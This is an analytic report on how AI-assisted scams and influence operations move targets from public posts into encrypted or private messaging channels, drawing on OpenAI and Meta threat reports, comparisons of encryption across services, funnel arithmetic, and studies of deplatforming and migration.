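# Moderating AI-enabled influence operations that move from open platforms into private channels

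## Influence operations, open platforms and private channels

In an influence operation, people try to shift opinion or politics while hiding who they are or whom they work for. Operators have long run these campaigns on open platforms, meaning services or parts of services where strangers can find and read posts, such as a public feed or the comments under a video. Some now use public posts mainly to make contact, then continue in a Telegram channel, a WhatsApp group or a one-to-one chat, where researchers, journalists and sometimes the messaging company see little of what they do.

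A language model can write the public posts and use a persona (an invented identity) to hold private conversations with many people at once. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent can also run the account itself, carrying out a task of several steps without constant human prompting.

### What sets an influence operation apart

Deception about identity separates an influence operation from ordinary persuasion. *Covert Campaigns* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley, 2024), a New York University study of political propaganda on messaging apps, describes a "war room" in New Delhi where volunteers and hired workers of the Indian National Congress, the country's biggest opposition party, sent pro-party messages to voters' phones. Sending such messages under the party's own name is campaigning, even if voters don't want them, but it would be an influence operation if the workers posed as undecided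 neighbours.

Whether a message is true is a separate question from whether its sender is deceptive, because a persona can spread accurate news for a hidden sponsor and a sincere person can pass on a falsehood. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has one policy for misinformation and separate rules against fake accounts, fraud and coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

Spammers send unwanted messages in bulk, usually to sell something or collect clicks. Fraudsters deceive people to take their money. Both may use the same kinds of fake account as political operators, but their aims differ. The best-documented cases of AI moving people from public contact into private chat are frauds, because a fraud leaves a victim, a payment and often a police report, while a shifted opinion leaves none of these. Fraud cases can show how operators get strangers into a private conversation, but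 they provide much less evidence of whether anyone in it changed a political view.

Meta has changed the definition of its term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019), by the company's head of cybersecurity policy, presented the rule as a tool against "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate". A later version of the policy covered only operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but Meta has since deleted that clause. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies the term to sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and whose operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the rule regardless of content or ideology, and calls the activity foreign interference if the operators are in a different country from their audience.

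A ring of fake investment advisers could meet that test without any political aim, and one paid writer with a hidden sponsor can run an influence operation without any network. The two terms only partly overlap, so a count of takedowns (the removal of an operation's accounts and pages in one action) is not necessarily a count of influence operations. Meta's security page still uses the older, political description of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but the more than 200 takedowns Meta has reported there since 2017 also cover cyber espionage, organised harassment and abuse of its reporting tools.

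Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. In its *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020*, Facebook (now Meta) gave two examples: a local candidate who posts campaign material on Pages without disclosing who runs them, and a marketing agency that writes posts to look like the work of individuals. On a strict reading, the candidate's Pages fit the definition of an influence operation, though few people would group them with a foreign government's troll network.

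### What end-to-end encryption hides

Almost every messaging app encrypts messages on their way to the company's servers. This stops eavesdroppers on the network, but with this encryption alone the company holds the keys and can read the messages. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys on users' devices, so only the people in the conversation can read them. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2024) explains in *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* that a provider that tries to look sees only "useless encrypted junk". So does a hacker who breaks into the servers, or a police force that subpoenas the provider. Anyone in the conversation can still copy, forward or report a message. End-to-end encryption also does not usually cover metadata, which is data about messages and accounts other than their content, such as who talks to whom and when.

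### Five kinds of space, from open to closed

"Private channel" is an umbrella term for messaging spaces outside public feeds, and those spaces differ a great deal in how closed they are.

A public feed is the most open kind of online space. Strangers find posts through search, recommendations and shared links, and anyone on the service can read them. The provider sees both the content and the behaviour of the accounts posting it, and outside researchers can also see the content.

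A broadcast channel is a one-to-many feed inside a messaging app. When WhatsApp introduced Channels in 2023, it announced a searchable directory and invite links that people could post online, and it let administrators keep a channel out of the directory. Administrators post, followers read, and neither can see the other's phone number. On Telegram, a channel can have unlimited subscribers, and each post carries the channel's name and photo instead of its writer's. A Telegram channel owner can also let subscribers send private messages without revealing a personal account, so subscribers can move from a public feed to a private conversation within the same app. Providers can generally read what channels publish. WhatsApp does not encrypt channels end to end by default, and Instagram tells users that its broadcast channels are not private. Green adds that the provider holds data on a channel's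 audience.

In a large group that people join by link, members can answer one another. Telegram allows up to 200,000 members in a group. If the administrators make a group public, anybody can read its entire history and join. Otherwise, anyone with the invite link can join until an administrator revokes it. Signal, a non-profit messaging service, allows 1,000 members and has similar links. In *Link Up with Group Links*, Signal suggests sharing one on Twitter to gather interested people quickly. Signal cannot see the link, the group's title or its members.

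A group can therefore be open to any stranger but unreadable by the organisation that runs the service. Strangers cannot get into an invite-only Telegram group, but Telegram's servers hold the text of its messages. A company that can read messages may still not act on them. In its answer on copyright complaints, Telegram says that private groups and chats are private among their participants and that it does not process requests about them.

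A small group usually grows when a member adds someone, and only members can find or read it. WhatsApp cannot read a group's messages, but it knows the members' phone numbers and the group's name, description and picture, and it uses this information to ban groups it believes are abusive. Telegram can also read the messages. Signal has no record of group membership or titles, as its *Group chats* help page explains.

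A one-to-one chat is the most closed channel, since no other user can find or read it, but it is often easy to start. On Telegram, a stranger without someone's phone number can still message them if the two share a group or the person has a public username. Everyone in a large public group can therefore message any other member privately. What the provider sees of the conversation depends on the service.

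### Which services encrypt what

The Partnership for Information and Democracy's *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026), a report for a group of 57 states, rates encryption as "full" on Signal, "partial" on WhatsApp and Viber, and "low" on Telegram. Viber encrypts one-to-one and group chats end to end, but not communities and channels. The comparison does not include Discord, a chat service built around shared servers.

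| Service | Encrypts end to end | Leaves open to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Personal chats, group chats and calls, by default | Channels; messages to Meta AI; chats with businesses that store their messages with Meta; group names and descriptions |
| Telegram | "Secret chats" between two people, if they switch them on; calls | Ordinary one-to-one chats; all text in groups; channels |
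| Signal | Messages, calls, groups, profiles and contacts, by default | When an account was created and last connected |
| Discord | Voice and video calls, by default since March 2026 | All text, including direct messages; Stage channels, which broadcast audio to large audiences |

Telegram users must turn on end-to-end encryption separately for each conversation, although many people believe the service encrypts everything this way. Green wrote about this in August 2024, after French police had arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, and nearly every news report had called the service an "encrypted messaging app". Green needed at least four taps to turn on the feature on an iPhone, and the other person had to be online at that moment. The feature does not exist for group text chats. Green concludes that most one-to-one conversations, and every group chat, are probably visible on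 Telegram's servers.

In *Apple Privacy Labels Explained*, Telegram states that it stores messages, photos and documents from ordinary "cloud" chats on its servers, encrypted and with the keys in other data centres, so that users can open their history on any device and do not lose it with their phone. Telegram adds that forcing it to give up data would take several court orders from different jurisdictions, and that it has never disclosed a user's messages to anyone. It became somewhat more willing to share account data in September 2024. Schneider (2024) reports in *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* that it may now disclose a criminal suspect's IP address and phone number on a valid judicial order. An operator in an ordinary Telegram group therefore relies on the company's policy and the law for secrecy, because the encryption does not prevent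 Telegram from reading the messages.

In 2026, Discord announced encryption for every call. It has no current plans to extend this to text messages, explaining that it built many features on the assumption that it could read them. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Discord also cited the need for content moderation.

Which private messages a platform can read keeps changing. Meta removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram direct messages on 8 May 2026, saying that very few users had opted in (The Next Web, *Discord now encrypts every voice and video call by default*, 2026). TikTok also announced that it would stop offering the feature, according to The Record's *Discord migrates all users to end-to-end encryption by default*, while Apple and Google were extending it to conversations between iPhones and Android phones. When a persona moves someone from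 an Instagram comment to an Instagram direct message, the public can no longer see the exchange, but Meta still can. If they then move to WhatsApp, Meta can't read the text either.

Even when chats are encrypted, WhatsApp collects some data about its users. Its privacy policy for Europe (WhatsApp, 2025) lists the time, frequency and duration of a user's activity, the device and the IP address. WhatsApp keeps no general log of who messages whom, but states that it can see this once it has identified a case of abuse, such as an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute. When a user reports a sender or group, WhatsApp receives the last five messages from them, according to its help page *How to block and report someone*. Facebook Messenger also forwards recent messages when a user reports an encrypted chat, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*.

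Signal could give investigators of an influence operation very little beyond when an account was created and last connected, because it keeps little else. Signal (2026) published its response to a US grand jury that had asked only for those details about 37 phone numbers. Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on 24, and it supplied data on six.

### What operators gain and lose in private

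Private spaces attract operators partly because people trust what reaches them there. The Partnership for Information and Democracy observes that users experience each message as a personal or group exchange, so it feels authentic even when it comes from a coordinated campaign. Moderation is also weaker. Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues, who interviewed political propagandists in 17 countries, found that end-to-end encryption helps them hide from electoral authorities and withstand the removals they would face on Facebook or YouTube. Operators can also keep messaging a subscriber or phone contact, whereas a public post drops out of the feed within hours or days.

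The effect on people's opinions is much less certain. In the same researchers' survey of more than 4,500 messaging-app users in nine countries, 52% said that political content from strangers on these apps had influenced their opinions "significantly" or "somewhat". People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the strangers would have included open campaigners as well as covert ones, so the figure is weak evidence of the messages' effect, though it is good evidence that political messages from strangers are common in private spaces.

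Moving to private channels limits an operation's reach. Recommendation systems do not show closed groups to strangers, and a WhatsApp group can have at most 1,024 members. Forwarding and broadcast channels recover some of the audience, but broadcast channels give up the secrecy. To bring new people into a closed space, an operator usually has to find them somewhere open and persuade them to follow a link or write to a number. This path from public contact to private conversation is called a funnel, and people drop out at each step. Outsiders can see where it starts, and investigators have documented several funnels.

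Three questions matter most for moderators. The first is whether removing a network pushes its operators and followers into private spaces, where the company that banned it may no longer be able to see them. The second is whether AI makes operators more effective in those spaces or only makes their operations cheaper to run. The third is where anyone can still act against operations that do move, whether at the public post that carries the link, in the metadata a provider keeps, or through recipients who report the chat.

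## How operations lead people from public posts to private chats

A typical funnel has five steps. The operator makes public contact through an advert, a post or a comment, sorts the people who respond, invites some of them into a private channel, talks to them there, and then asks for something. In a fraud the request is for money, while in politics it may be for a vote, a forwarded message or help with recruiting others, and some operators never ask for anything.

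Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from fraud cases. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can see what operators type into its models, including targets' messages pasted in for translation. Meta can see what operators' accounts do on Facebook and Instagram, but it usually can't follow a target who moves to another company's app.

### Date Bait, from advert to last payment

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scam that targeted men in Indonesia and very likely operated from Cambodia. OpenAI, which named the scam "Date Bait", reconstructed it mainly from the operators' own prompts.

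The operators reached the public through paid social media adverts. They had ChatGPT write promotional texts for an invented dating and escort service, "Klub Romantis", and ran them with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Anyone who clicked could talk to an AI chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist, which asked the man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships. Men who had clicked out of curiosity could drop out at this point without taking up any worker's time, and those who answered showed the operators what they wanted to hear.

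The chatbot then sent him to Telegram with a promo code and a tracking link, the kind marketers use to see which advert brought in which customer. OpenAI compares the workflow to a cold-outreach sales programme. The operation had departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team".

On Telegram, some messages came from human workers using ChatGPT, and others were automated through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software call a model. The receptionist persona became more romantic and explicit, then offered the man a place on a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". The platform showed him "available girls" and a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on bonuses and prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, she passed him to a "mentor", a worker who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete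 a series of increasingly expensive "tasks": a VIP card, a contribution to a chosen girl's competition, and a hotel deposit.

The operators called the final request the "kill". They invented a "verification deposit" or a "compensation settlement", and ChatGPT compiled daily reports that estimated each target's kill value. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data-processing error that had never happened. That is roughly $1,200, so OpenAI's figure of $12,000 looks like an error. Once the workers thought a victim had paid all he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case closed.

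AI reduced the work needed in the middle of this funnel. A chatbot could question everyone who clicked, and ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. AI probably did less to attract people in the first place. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts were a key driver of engagement. In its other cases, posts from the same AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on how popular the posting account was.

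OpenAI estimates that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. It based this on the scammers' own messages, which suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and workers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. The prompts are much better evidence of how the operation worked than of how much it earned.

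### Other ways into a private chat

Operations can also begin with private messages instead of public posts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes "Wrong Number", another scam that probably ran from Cambodia. The scammers texted apparently random British phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator, and offered high pay for trivial work. One supposed employer promised more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand. People who responded went to WhatsApp, then to a "mentor" on Telegram. Each change of service gives the target another chance to drop out, but it also scatters the evidence, in this case among a phone network and two messaging companies.

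The operators used AI mostly for translation, turning each incoming message into Chinese and their replies into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. ChatGPT had written the text message that reached the investigator, but the introductions on the messaging apps seem to have been stock wording that the operators sent to everyone without its help. The operators later asked for deposits, some of several hundred dollars, or for cryptocurrency. Some "employees" demanded refunds, so at least a few people had paid, though OpenAI could not say how many.

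In at least one "Wrong Number" chat, a worker had the model write a conversation in which several personas discussed their earnings. A later Cambodian operation used scripted group conversations like this for its entire private stage. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the operation texted American phone numbers, inviting people into WhatsApp groups with names close to that of a real investment firm. A newcomer would soon see about half a dozen accounts chatting about investments. One posed as the expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had translated the whole exchange from Chinese in a single block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told targets that a competitor had made false reports.

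Funnels can also target people who are looking for help. In "False Witness", another Cambodian case in OpenAI's 2026 collection, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. They invented at least six law firms and copied the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Clicking "file a complaint" on the copied site opened a Telegram chat with an impostor.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers ran and combined romance, investment, gambling and fake-police schemes, so a dating persona might build trust for weeks and then bring up gold trading. They used ChatGPT to write and translate their chats on WhatsApp and Telegram. They told targets to keep the conversations secret,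 which also makes it less likely that a relative will step in or anyone will report the account. As with "Date Bait", the scammers' own messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm the losses. Some of the workers may themselves have been trafficked.

In the case called "Silver Lining Playbook", a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, drafted emails from a consulting firm called "Nimbus Hub" to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The drafts flattered the recipient's public-sector background, offered well-paid, vaguely described advisory work, and always pressed for a first video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. One user also asked how to install software for swapping faces in live video. OpenAI sees this as possible recruitment by an intelligence service. It was not a fraud,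 and may not have been an influence operation. OpenAI found no sign that anyone replied and could not tell whether the users ever sent the emails. Someone courting officials needs only one of them to answer, so such a campaign can contact very few people.

### Meta's Fraud Attack Chain

Meta divides a scam differently. The Fraud Attack Chain, which it introduced in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), has five stages:

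1. Build infrastructure: scammers gather premises, devices and ways to take payments.
2. Prepare digital assets: they create, buy or steal accounts and set up websites.
3. Engage: they make contact, win trust and often move the target to another service.
4. Execute: the target hands over money or information.
5. Clean up: they launder the money and reuse the equipment.

Four of the funnel's five steps, from the advert to the private conversation, fall within the chain's "engage" stage, so the chain is not much help in working out where people drop out. It is more useful for deciding who can act. Police can act against premises and equipment, platforms against fake accounts, and banks once money moves.

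Meta removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts tied to criminal scam syndicates in 2025, according to the March 2026 edition of its *Adversarial Threat Report*. It disables most such accounts before they contact anyone, so it often cannot tell what kind of scam they were for. About a quarter of the syndicates' accounts had attempted investment scams, which often send people to messaging groups that supposedly offer expert tips.

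The August edition of the *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) contains Meta's clearest examples of operations using AI to attract potential targets. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that had flooded large Facebook Groups with AI-generated or AI-altered images, celebrity content and emotional posts about religion or politics. The network contacted people who engaged with a post, told them they had won a giveaway and sent them off the platform, where it asked for personal details and then for a fee to release the prize. Another network used AI-made religious pictures to find receptive people and appears to have moved them into chat groups and onto websites that asked for "donations".

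The giveaway network put coded strings in its captions. Meta believes these strings tracked each campaign's performance, as the tracking link did in "Date Bait". The network's core was in Nigeria, and most of its targets were in the United States. Many people who saw the posts took them for ordinary junk, so they had no reason to report them. Instead of relying on user reports, Meta recommends looking for coordination between accounts, shared devices and the path to off-platform payments.

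Meta removed over 2,000 accounts, mainly from Ghana and Nigeria, that steered members of the West African diaspora to outside websites and direct messages. Most of their activity on Facebook and Instagram was preparation, and Meta found the accounts only because an anti-fraud organisation had passed on suspicious email addresses.

Meta has seen scammers use AI at every stage of a fraud, but it has not found one that AI runs from start to finish. The main obstacles are opening convincing accounts that can receive money, moving the money without alarming the victim, and laundering it. An influence operation takes no money from its audience, so these obstacles protect voters less than they protect the targets of fraud. Platforms can still detect automated accounts in both cases.

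### Political funnels

Political funnels are much less well measured than fraud funnels. The fullest study, by Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues, uses interviews and a survey and reports no click, join or retention rates. Its interviewees work in political persuasion and some sell it as a service, so they have reasons to make their methods sound effective. Some interviewees campaign openly for a party, which is not an influence operation.

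Their accounts from India describe most of the five steps, though no single campaign is documented from start to finish. Operatives collected phone numbers door to door, worked with data brokers, joined existing groups and set up new ones, often years before an election. In Maharashtra, a poster offered help with voter registration through a QR code. The code led to the website of a politician from the far-right Maharashtra Navnirman Sena party, and the site prompted visitors for a phone number. Organisers commonly recruit people into WhatsApp groups this way.

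By 2024 WhatsApp had become better at spotting large groups created automatically, so some operatives added numbers to existing groups a few at a time. They mixed ordinary voters with fellow propagandists, who took turns posting political messages and agreeing with them. The fake investors' chat used the same tactic, but these groups included real voters.

The most complete political parallel to "Date Bait" also comes from India. Volunteers for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party run WhatsApp groups and spread inflammatory messages through accounts outside the party's official operation. Some of these accounts then used direct messages to recruit the most active and loyal supporters into militant organisations. The people running them had learned whom to approach from months of group activity, information that the receptionist's menu provided in a few seconds.

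Other operatives relied on advertising. Political consultants in Ukraine obtained verified business accounts on Viber under false pretences, then used social media campaigns and billboards with QR codes to get people to join their mailing lists. Telegram bans political adverts, but propagandists told Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues that they had advertised their election channels and groups in popular news channels.

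In Mexico, propagandists set up a WhatsApp channel that imitated *Animal Político*, a respected news outlet, and got WhatsApp to verify it. They posted misleading material there, coordinated engagement with it and forwarded the posts to other groups and channels. Every forwarded post carried a "view channel" link, so people who saw it in a private group could open the fake outlet's channel directly. The propagandists used the channel's growth to sell their services to local politicians until the channel was shut down, probably after users reported it to WhatsApp.

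In the Hungarian case, operators used a Telegram bot to automatically forward smears against LGBTQ people and pro-democracy groups before the 2024 European elections. The bot could send a message to many chats, but there is no evidence that anyone invited readers into a more private conversation.

Across the nine countries the researchers surveyed, 62% of messaging-app users had received political content on the apps, and 55% of those said some of it came from people or accounts they didn't recognise. That is about a third of all messaging-app users (62% x 55% = 34%).

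About two thirds of recipients in Hungary had received political content from strangers, compared with roughly 45% in Brazil, where more than half received it only from people they knew. A covert WhatsApp campaign in Brazil may therefore rely more on friends and relatives forwarding its messages than on strangers starting conversations. Forwarding is also cheap there because WhatsApp use doesn't count against prepaid data allowances. The survey cannot show how much of the content forwarded by friends came from such a campaign.

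Many political operations do not try to lead people from public posts to private chats. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, mostly runs adverts showing a picture with a few words on it. Meta reports that these adverts contain no links to outside websites and that the operation builds no audience, although related campaigns do send people to fake news sites. Another Russian network ran Facebook Pages with about 64,600 followers, as well as Telegram channels that impersonated Ukrainian politicians. Meta does not report how many people moved from the Pages to the channels.

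An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 came closer to personal contact. Its Instagram personas included a political scientist and a women's rights activist. They reshared posts by real pro-Palestinian influencers and tagged them, probably in the hope of being reposted. About 41,000 accounts followed the network, but it drew negligible engagement from real communities. Meta concludes that influence operators increasingly combine amplification with attempts to build relationships.

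OpenAI found that an operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, may have overlapped with recruitment. Most of the operation's accounts wrote comments and articles about the case. Some also had ChatGPT write cold-outreach messages for women's groups on yoga, meditation and shamanism, themes that press reports connect with recruitment into the alleged cult. OpenAI could not establish what the groups were.

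Extremist organisations use the same steps, though again there are no published rates. Meta removed about 1,600 accounts, Pages and groups belonging to a terrorist organisation on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. Some of the accounts tried to recruit fighters, including by contacting young people directly on Messenger, while others published propaganda and pointed audiences to other services.

### The arithmetic of a funnel

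The number of people an operation reaches in private is a product of four numbers:

people reached privately = views x click rate x join rate x share who stay

As an invented example, suppose that one million people see a post, 1% of them click, 10% of those who click join the private channel, and half of those who join stay. The post brings 10,000 clicks, 1,000 joins and 500 people who stay, so the operator needs 2,000 views for each person who stays.

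Because the numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Halving all four leaves about 31 people, a sixteenth of the original 500. Different interventions act on different rates:

| Intervention | What it changes | Invented change | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing adverts and accounts early | Views | 1,000,000 to 500,000 | 250 |
| Blocking a link or warning people about it | Click rate | 1% to 0.25% | 125 |
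| Closing the group or cancelling its invite link | Join rate | 10% to 2% | 100 |
| Warnings inside the chat, user reports, bans on the persona's account | Share who stay | 50% to 20% | 200 |

Companies already do all of these things. Meta's systems usually block Doppelganger's adverts before anyone sees them, and Meta also blocks scam domains. When WhatsApp banned the fake investors' groups, nobody else could join them. Meta has tested a warning on Messenger that appears when a new contact sends a suspicious message and offers an AI review of the chat. Fraud has one more rate, the share of people who pay, which a bank can lower by stopping a transfer.

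The rates in the table depend on each other. Suppose the receptionist's menu in "Date Bait" had turned away half of the 1,000 people who would otherwise have joined, and that all of them would have left anyway. The join rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and the share who stay would rise from 50% to 100%. The operators would still have 500 people, with half as many chats to staff. A low join rate can mean that the operation is sorting people well, so it isn't enough to show that defenses are working.

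Operators can also make up for a lower click rate with more views. If a warning halves the click rate, an operator can buy twice as many adverts and still get 500 people, at twice the advertising cost per person. The higher cost matters a great deal to fraudsters, who have to make a profit, but less to a state that doesn't expect to earn back what it spends on influence.

The formula also counts only people who arrive through the public post. The Mexican channel also recruited through its own audience, and "Wrong Number" encouraged its "employees" to bring in others. If each person who stays brings in *r* others who also stay, the 500 become 500 + 500*r* + 500*r*² + …, which equals 500 / (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. With a hypothetical *r* of 0.2 the total is 625, and with 0.5 it is 1,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the channel keeps growing without further public posts until it runs out of people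 to recruit, so removing the original post no longer stops the growth.

WhatsApp restricts a similar person-to-person spread by limiting forwarding. Users can send a forwarded message to at most five chats at a time, or to only one if it has already been forwarded five or more times in a row. A 2019 study of the early limits in Brazil and India, cited by Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues, found that they slowed the spread of messages but did not effectively block highly viral disinformation in public groups. WhatsApp has since allowed larger groups, so a single forward can now reach more people.

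Removing the advert, blocking the link or closing the invitation reduces the number of newcomers, but the operator can keep talking to the 500 people already in the private channel until they leave or the messaging service acts.

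## Where banned communities go, and what changes when they move

A platform can ban a person, a group or a whole community instead of removing single posts or links. Researchers call such bans deplatforming. Some members of a banned community stop participating, some join other groups on the same platform, and some move to another service, which researchers call migration.

Almost all the evidence on migration comes from extremist, conspiracy and harassment communities. Most of their members were probably sincere, unlike covert operators, who can come back with new accounts. None of the studies follows the audience of a covert political operation after a ban. The studies still matter for influence operations because an operation's followers are often real people who also have to decide whether to move.

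### Why the people who move look more active

In a hypothetical example, a platform bans a community of 10,000 members who post an average of five times a week, or 50,000 posts a week in total. Two thousand of them move to a new site, where they average eight posts a week. Because the average rose, the ban seems to have made people more active.

The 2,000 members who moved had each posted nine times a week before the ban, while the other 8,000 had posted only four times. Total posts have fallen from 50,000 to 16,000 a week, and no individual posts more than before. The average per member rose only through self-selection, because the less active members didn't move.

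Self-selection can also make a community look more hostile. Suppose that before the ban 10% of the movers' posts were hostile, compared with 5% of everyone else's, for a total of 3,400 hostile posts, or 6.8% of all posts. If the movers behave exactly as before, the hostile share on the new site will be 10%. If it is 15%, only the rise from 10% to 15% reflects a change in their behavior, and the rise from 6.8% to 10% comes from who moved. The number of hostile posts still falls, from 3,400 to 2,400.

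After the ban, the community in the example has four fifths fewer members and two thirds fewer posts, and is harder for newcomers to find. The 2,000 committed people who remain talk mostly to each other, without the old moderators or the milder members, and are more hostile than they were. Supporters of the ban can fairly cite the first set of changes, and opponents the second. Reach matters more if an operation wants to sway large numbers of undecided voters, while a small committed core matters more if it wants recruits, as the accounts that steered Indian party supporters into militant organisations did.

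Researchers usually separate self-selection from real change by matching usernames across the two sites and comparing each person's behaviour before and after the ban. Many people keep their username to preserve their reputation, but this method misses anyone who picks a new one.

A community may also have been growing or shrinking before the ban. One way to account for this, called regression discontinuity, is to fit one trend line to the daily figures before the ban and another to the figures after it, then measure the gap between the lines on the day of the ban. Another method, difference-in-differences, compares people affected by a ban with similar people who weren't. If activity falls by 30 points in the first group and 10 points in the second, the estimated effect of the ban is a 20-point drop. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

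### Fewer members and fewer newcomers

The most detailed evidence that bans reduce a community's reach comes from Reddit, a site made up of discussion boards called subreddits. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a subreddit for "involuntary celibates", men who believe that their looks doom them to rejection. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Leading members of each community had set up a public website, and many users moved there.

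The researchers compared the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after it:

| | r/The_Donald, then thedonald.win | r/Incels, then incels.co |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| New users a day, by trend line | 215 → 137 | 225 → 10 |
| Posts a day, by trend line | 26,650 → 12,234 | 4,840 → 2,189 |
| All posts in 120 days | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |

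The trend-line rows give the values of the two fitted lines on the day of the moderation measure. Both communities lost more than half of their active members, and incels.co attracted hardly any newcomers.

The fall in posts is less clear. Posting halved at first on both sites but then rose again. Over four months, thedonald.win had only 10% fewer posts than its subreddit, and incels.co had 15% more than r/Incels. Part of the recovery at thedonald.win coincided with the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. r/Incels had been growing quickly before the ban and might have produced far more posts without it. Even so, about 2,300 people posted more on incels.co than 18,000 people had on Reddit.

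Self-selection explains part of this. As in the invented example, the members who moved were already the most active, and they posted less after moving. The researchers matched 8,651 usernames between r/The_Donald and its new site. On Reddit these people had averaged 127 posts each in four months, compared with 37 for the whole community, and the typical one posted a little over half as much after moving. The 286 matched members of r/Incels had averaged 320 posts, compared with 20 for their community, and typically posted about 70% as much afterwards.

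The matched users make up only about a fifth of the people who posted on thedonald.win and 13% of those on incels.co, and researchers cannot compare the rest with their earlier behavior. The matching also leaves out anyone who never posted on the new site, so it overstates how active quiet members became.

Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in 2019, long before banning it, which hid the subreddit from search and put a warning page in front of it. Its moderators responded by building the backup site and advertising it at the top of the subreddit for months. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms that use bans do so early, because a community's size at the time of the ban limits the size of its successor. The r/The_Donald case, which they studied, adds another reason to ban early, since gradual sanctions give leaders time to organise the move.

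In 2022, after a public campaign, Cloudflare and other companies that protect or connect websites stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members track and harass individuals. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found that the forum disappeared for about a week in September and again in October, then returned with roughly half its former users and posts. About 87% of casual members had left, but half of the core members, the 9% who had written 80% of the posts, stayed. Those who stayed posted about three times a day instead of 3.5, so the drop in posts came mainly from people leaving.

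The campaign also drew attention to the forum. Searches for it rose sevenfold when Cloudflare withdrew, and visits briefly rose by about half. Around 1,500 new people had joined by the end of the year, and they soon posted about as often as the core members.

Bans on individuals also reduce public interest in them. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 politicians, media figures and internet personalities. They compared people already banned with people banned later. After 12 months, bans had reduced Google searches for a person by an estimated 63% and views of their Wikipedia page by 43%. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because a ban often follows a scandal that attracts attention.

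Searches and page views are good measures of whether new people are discovering an influencer, but they show much less about existing followers, because someone who has joined the influencer's Telegram channel receives every post without searching.

After a platform bans accounts, its remaining users generally see less harmful material. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 users to study Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They found that the removal reduced the circulation of misinformation on Twitter.

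Facebook's removals of hate organisations had a smaller effect. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. It followed 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with those members' posts. On average, they saw 4.9 hateful items a day before the removals and nearly half an item fewer afterwards, a fall of about 10%. The fall remained when the removed members' own posts were excluded.

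Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked at Meta, infer that the organisations could not reach their wider audience by other routes, because audience members would otherwise have kept posting hate on Facebook. This inference is weak because the data cover only Facebook, and people who moved their hateful conversations to Telegram would also post less hate on Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi themselves cite work by the political scientist Tamar Mitts on banned organisations that rebuilt elsewhere.

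### When a ban reduces nothing

Amazon's removal of Parler from its servers is the clearest counterexample. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right and conspiracy theorists, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, compared active Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites. Their data came from panels run by the research company Nielsen, which pays people to let software record what they visit on their computers or phones.

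The chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe service on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Overall use of fringe services, including Parler, did not change significantly. This comparison included only 344 Parler users, but use of rival sites such as Gab and Rumble also grew in the full panels of more than 112,000 people.

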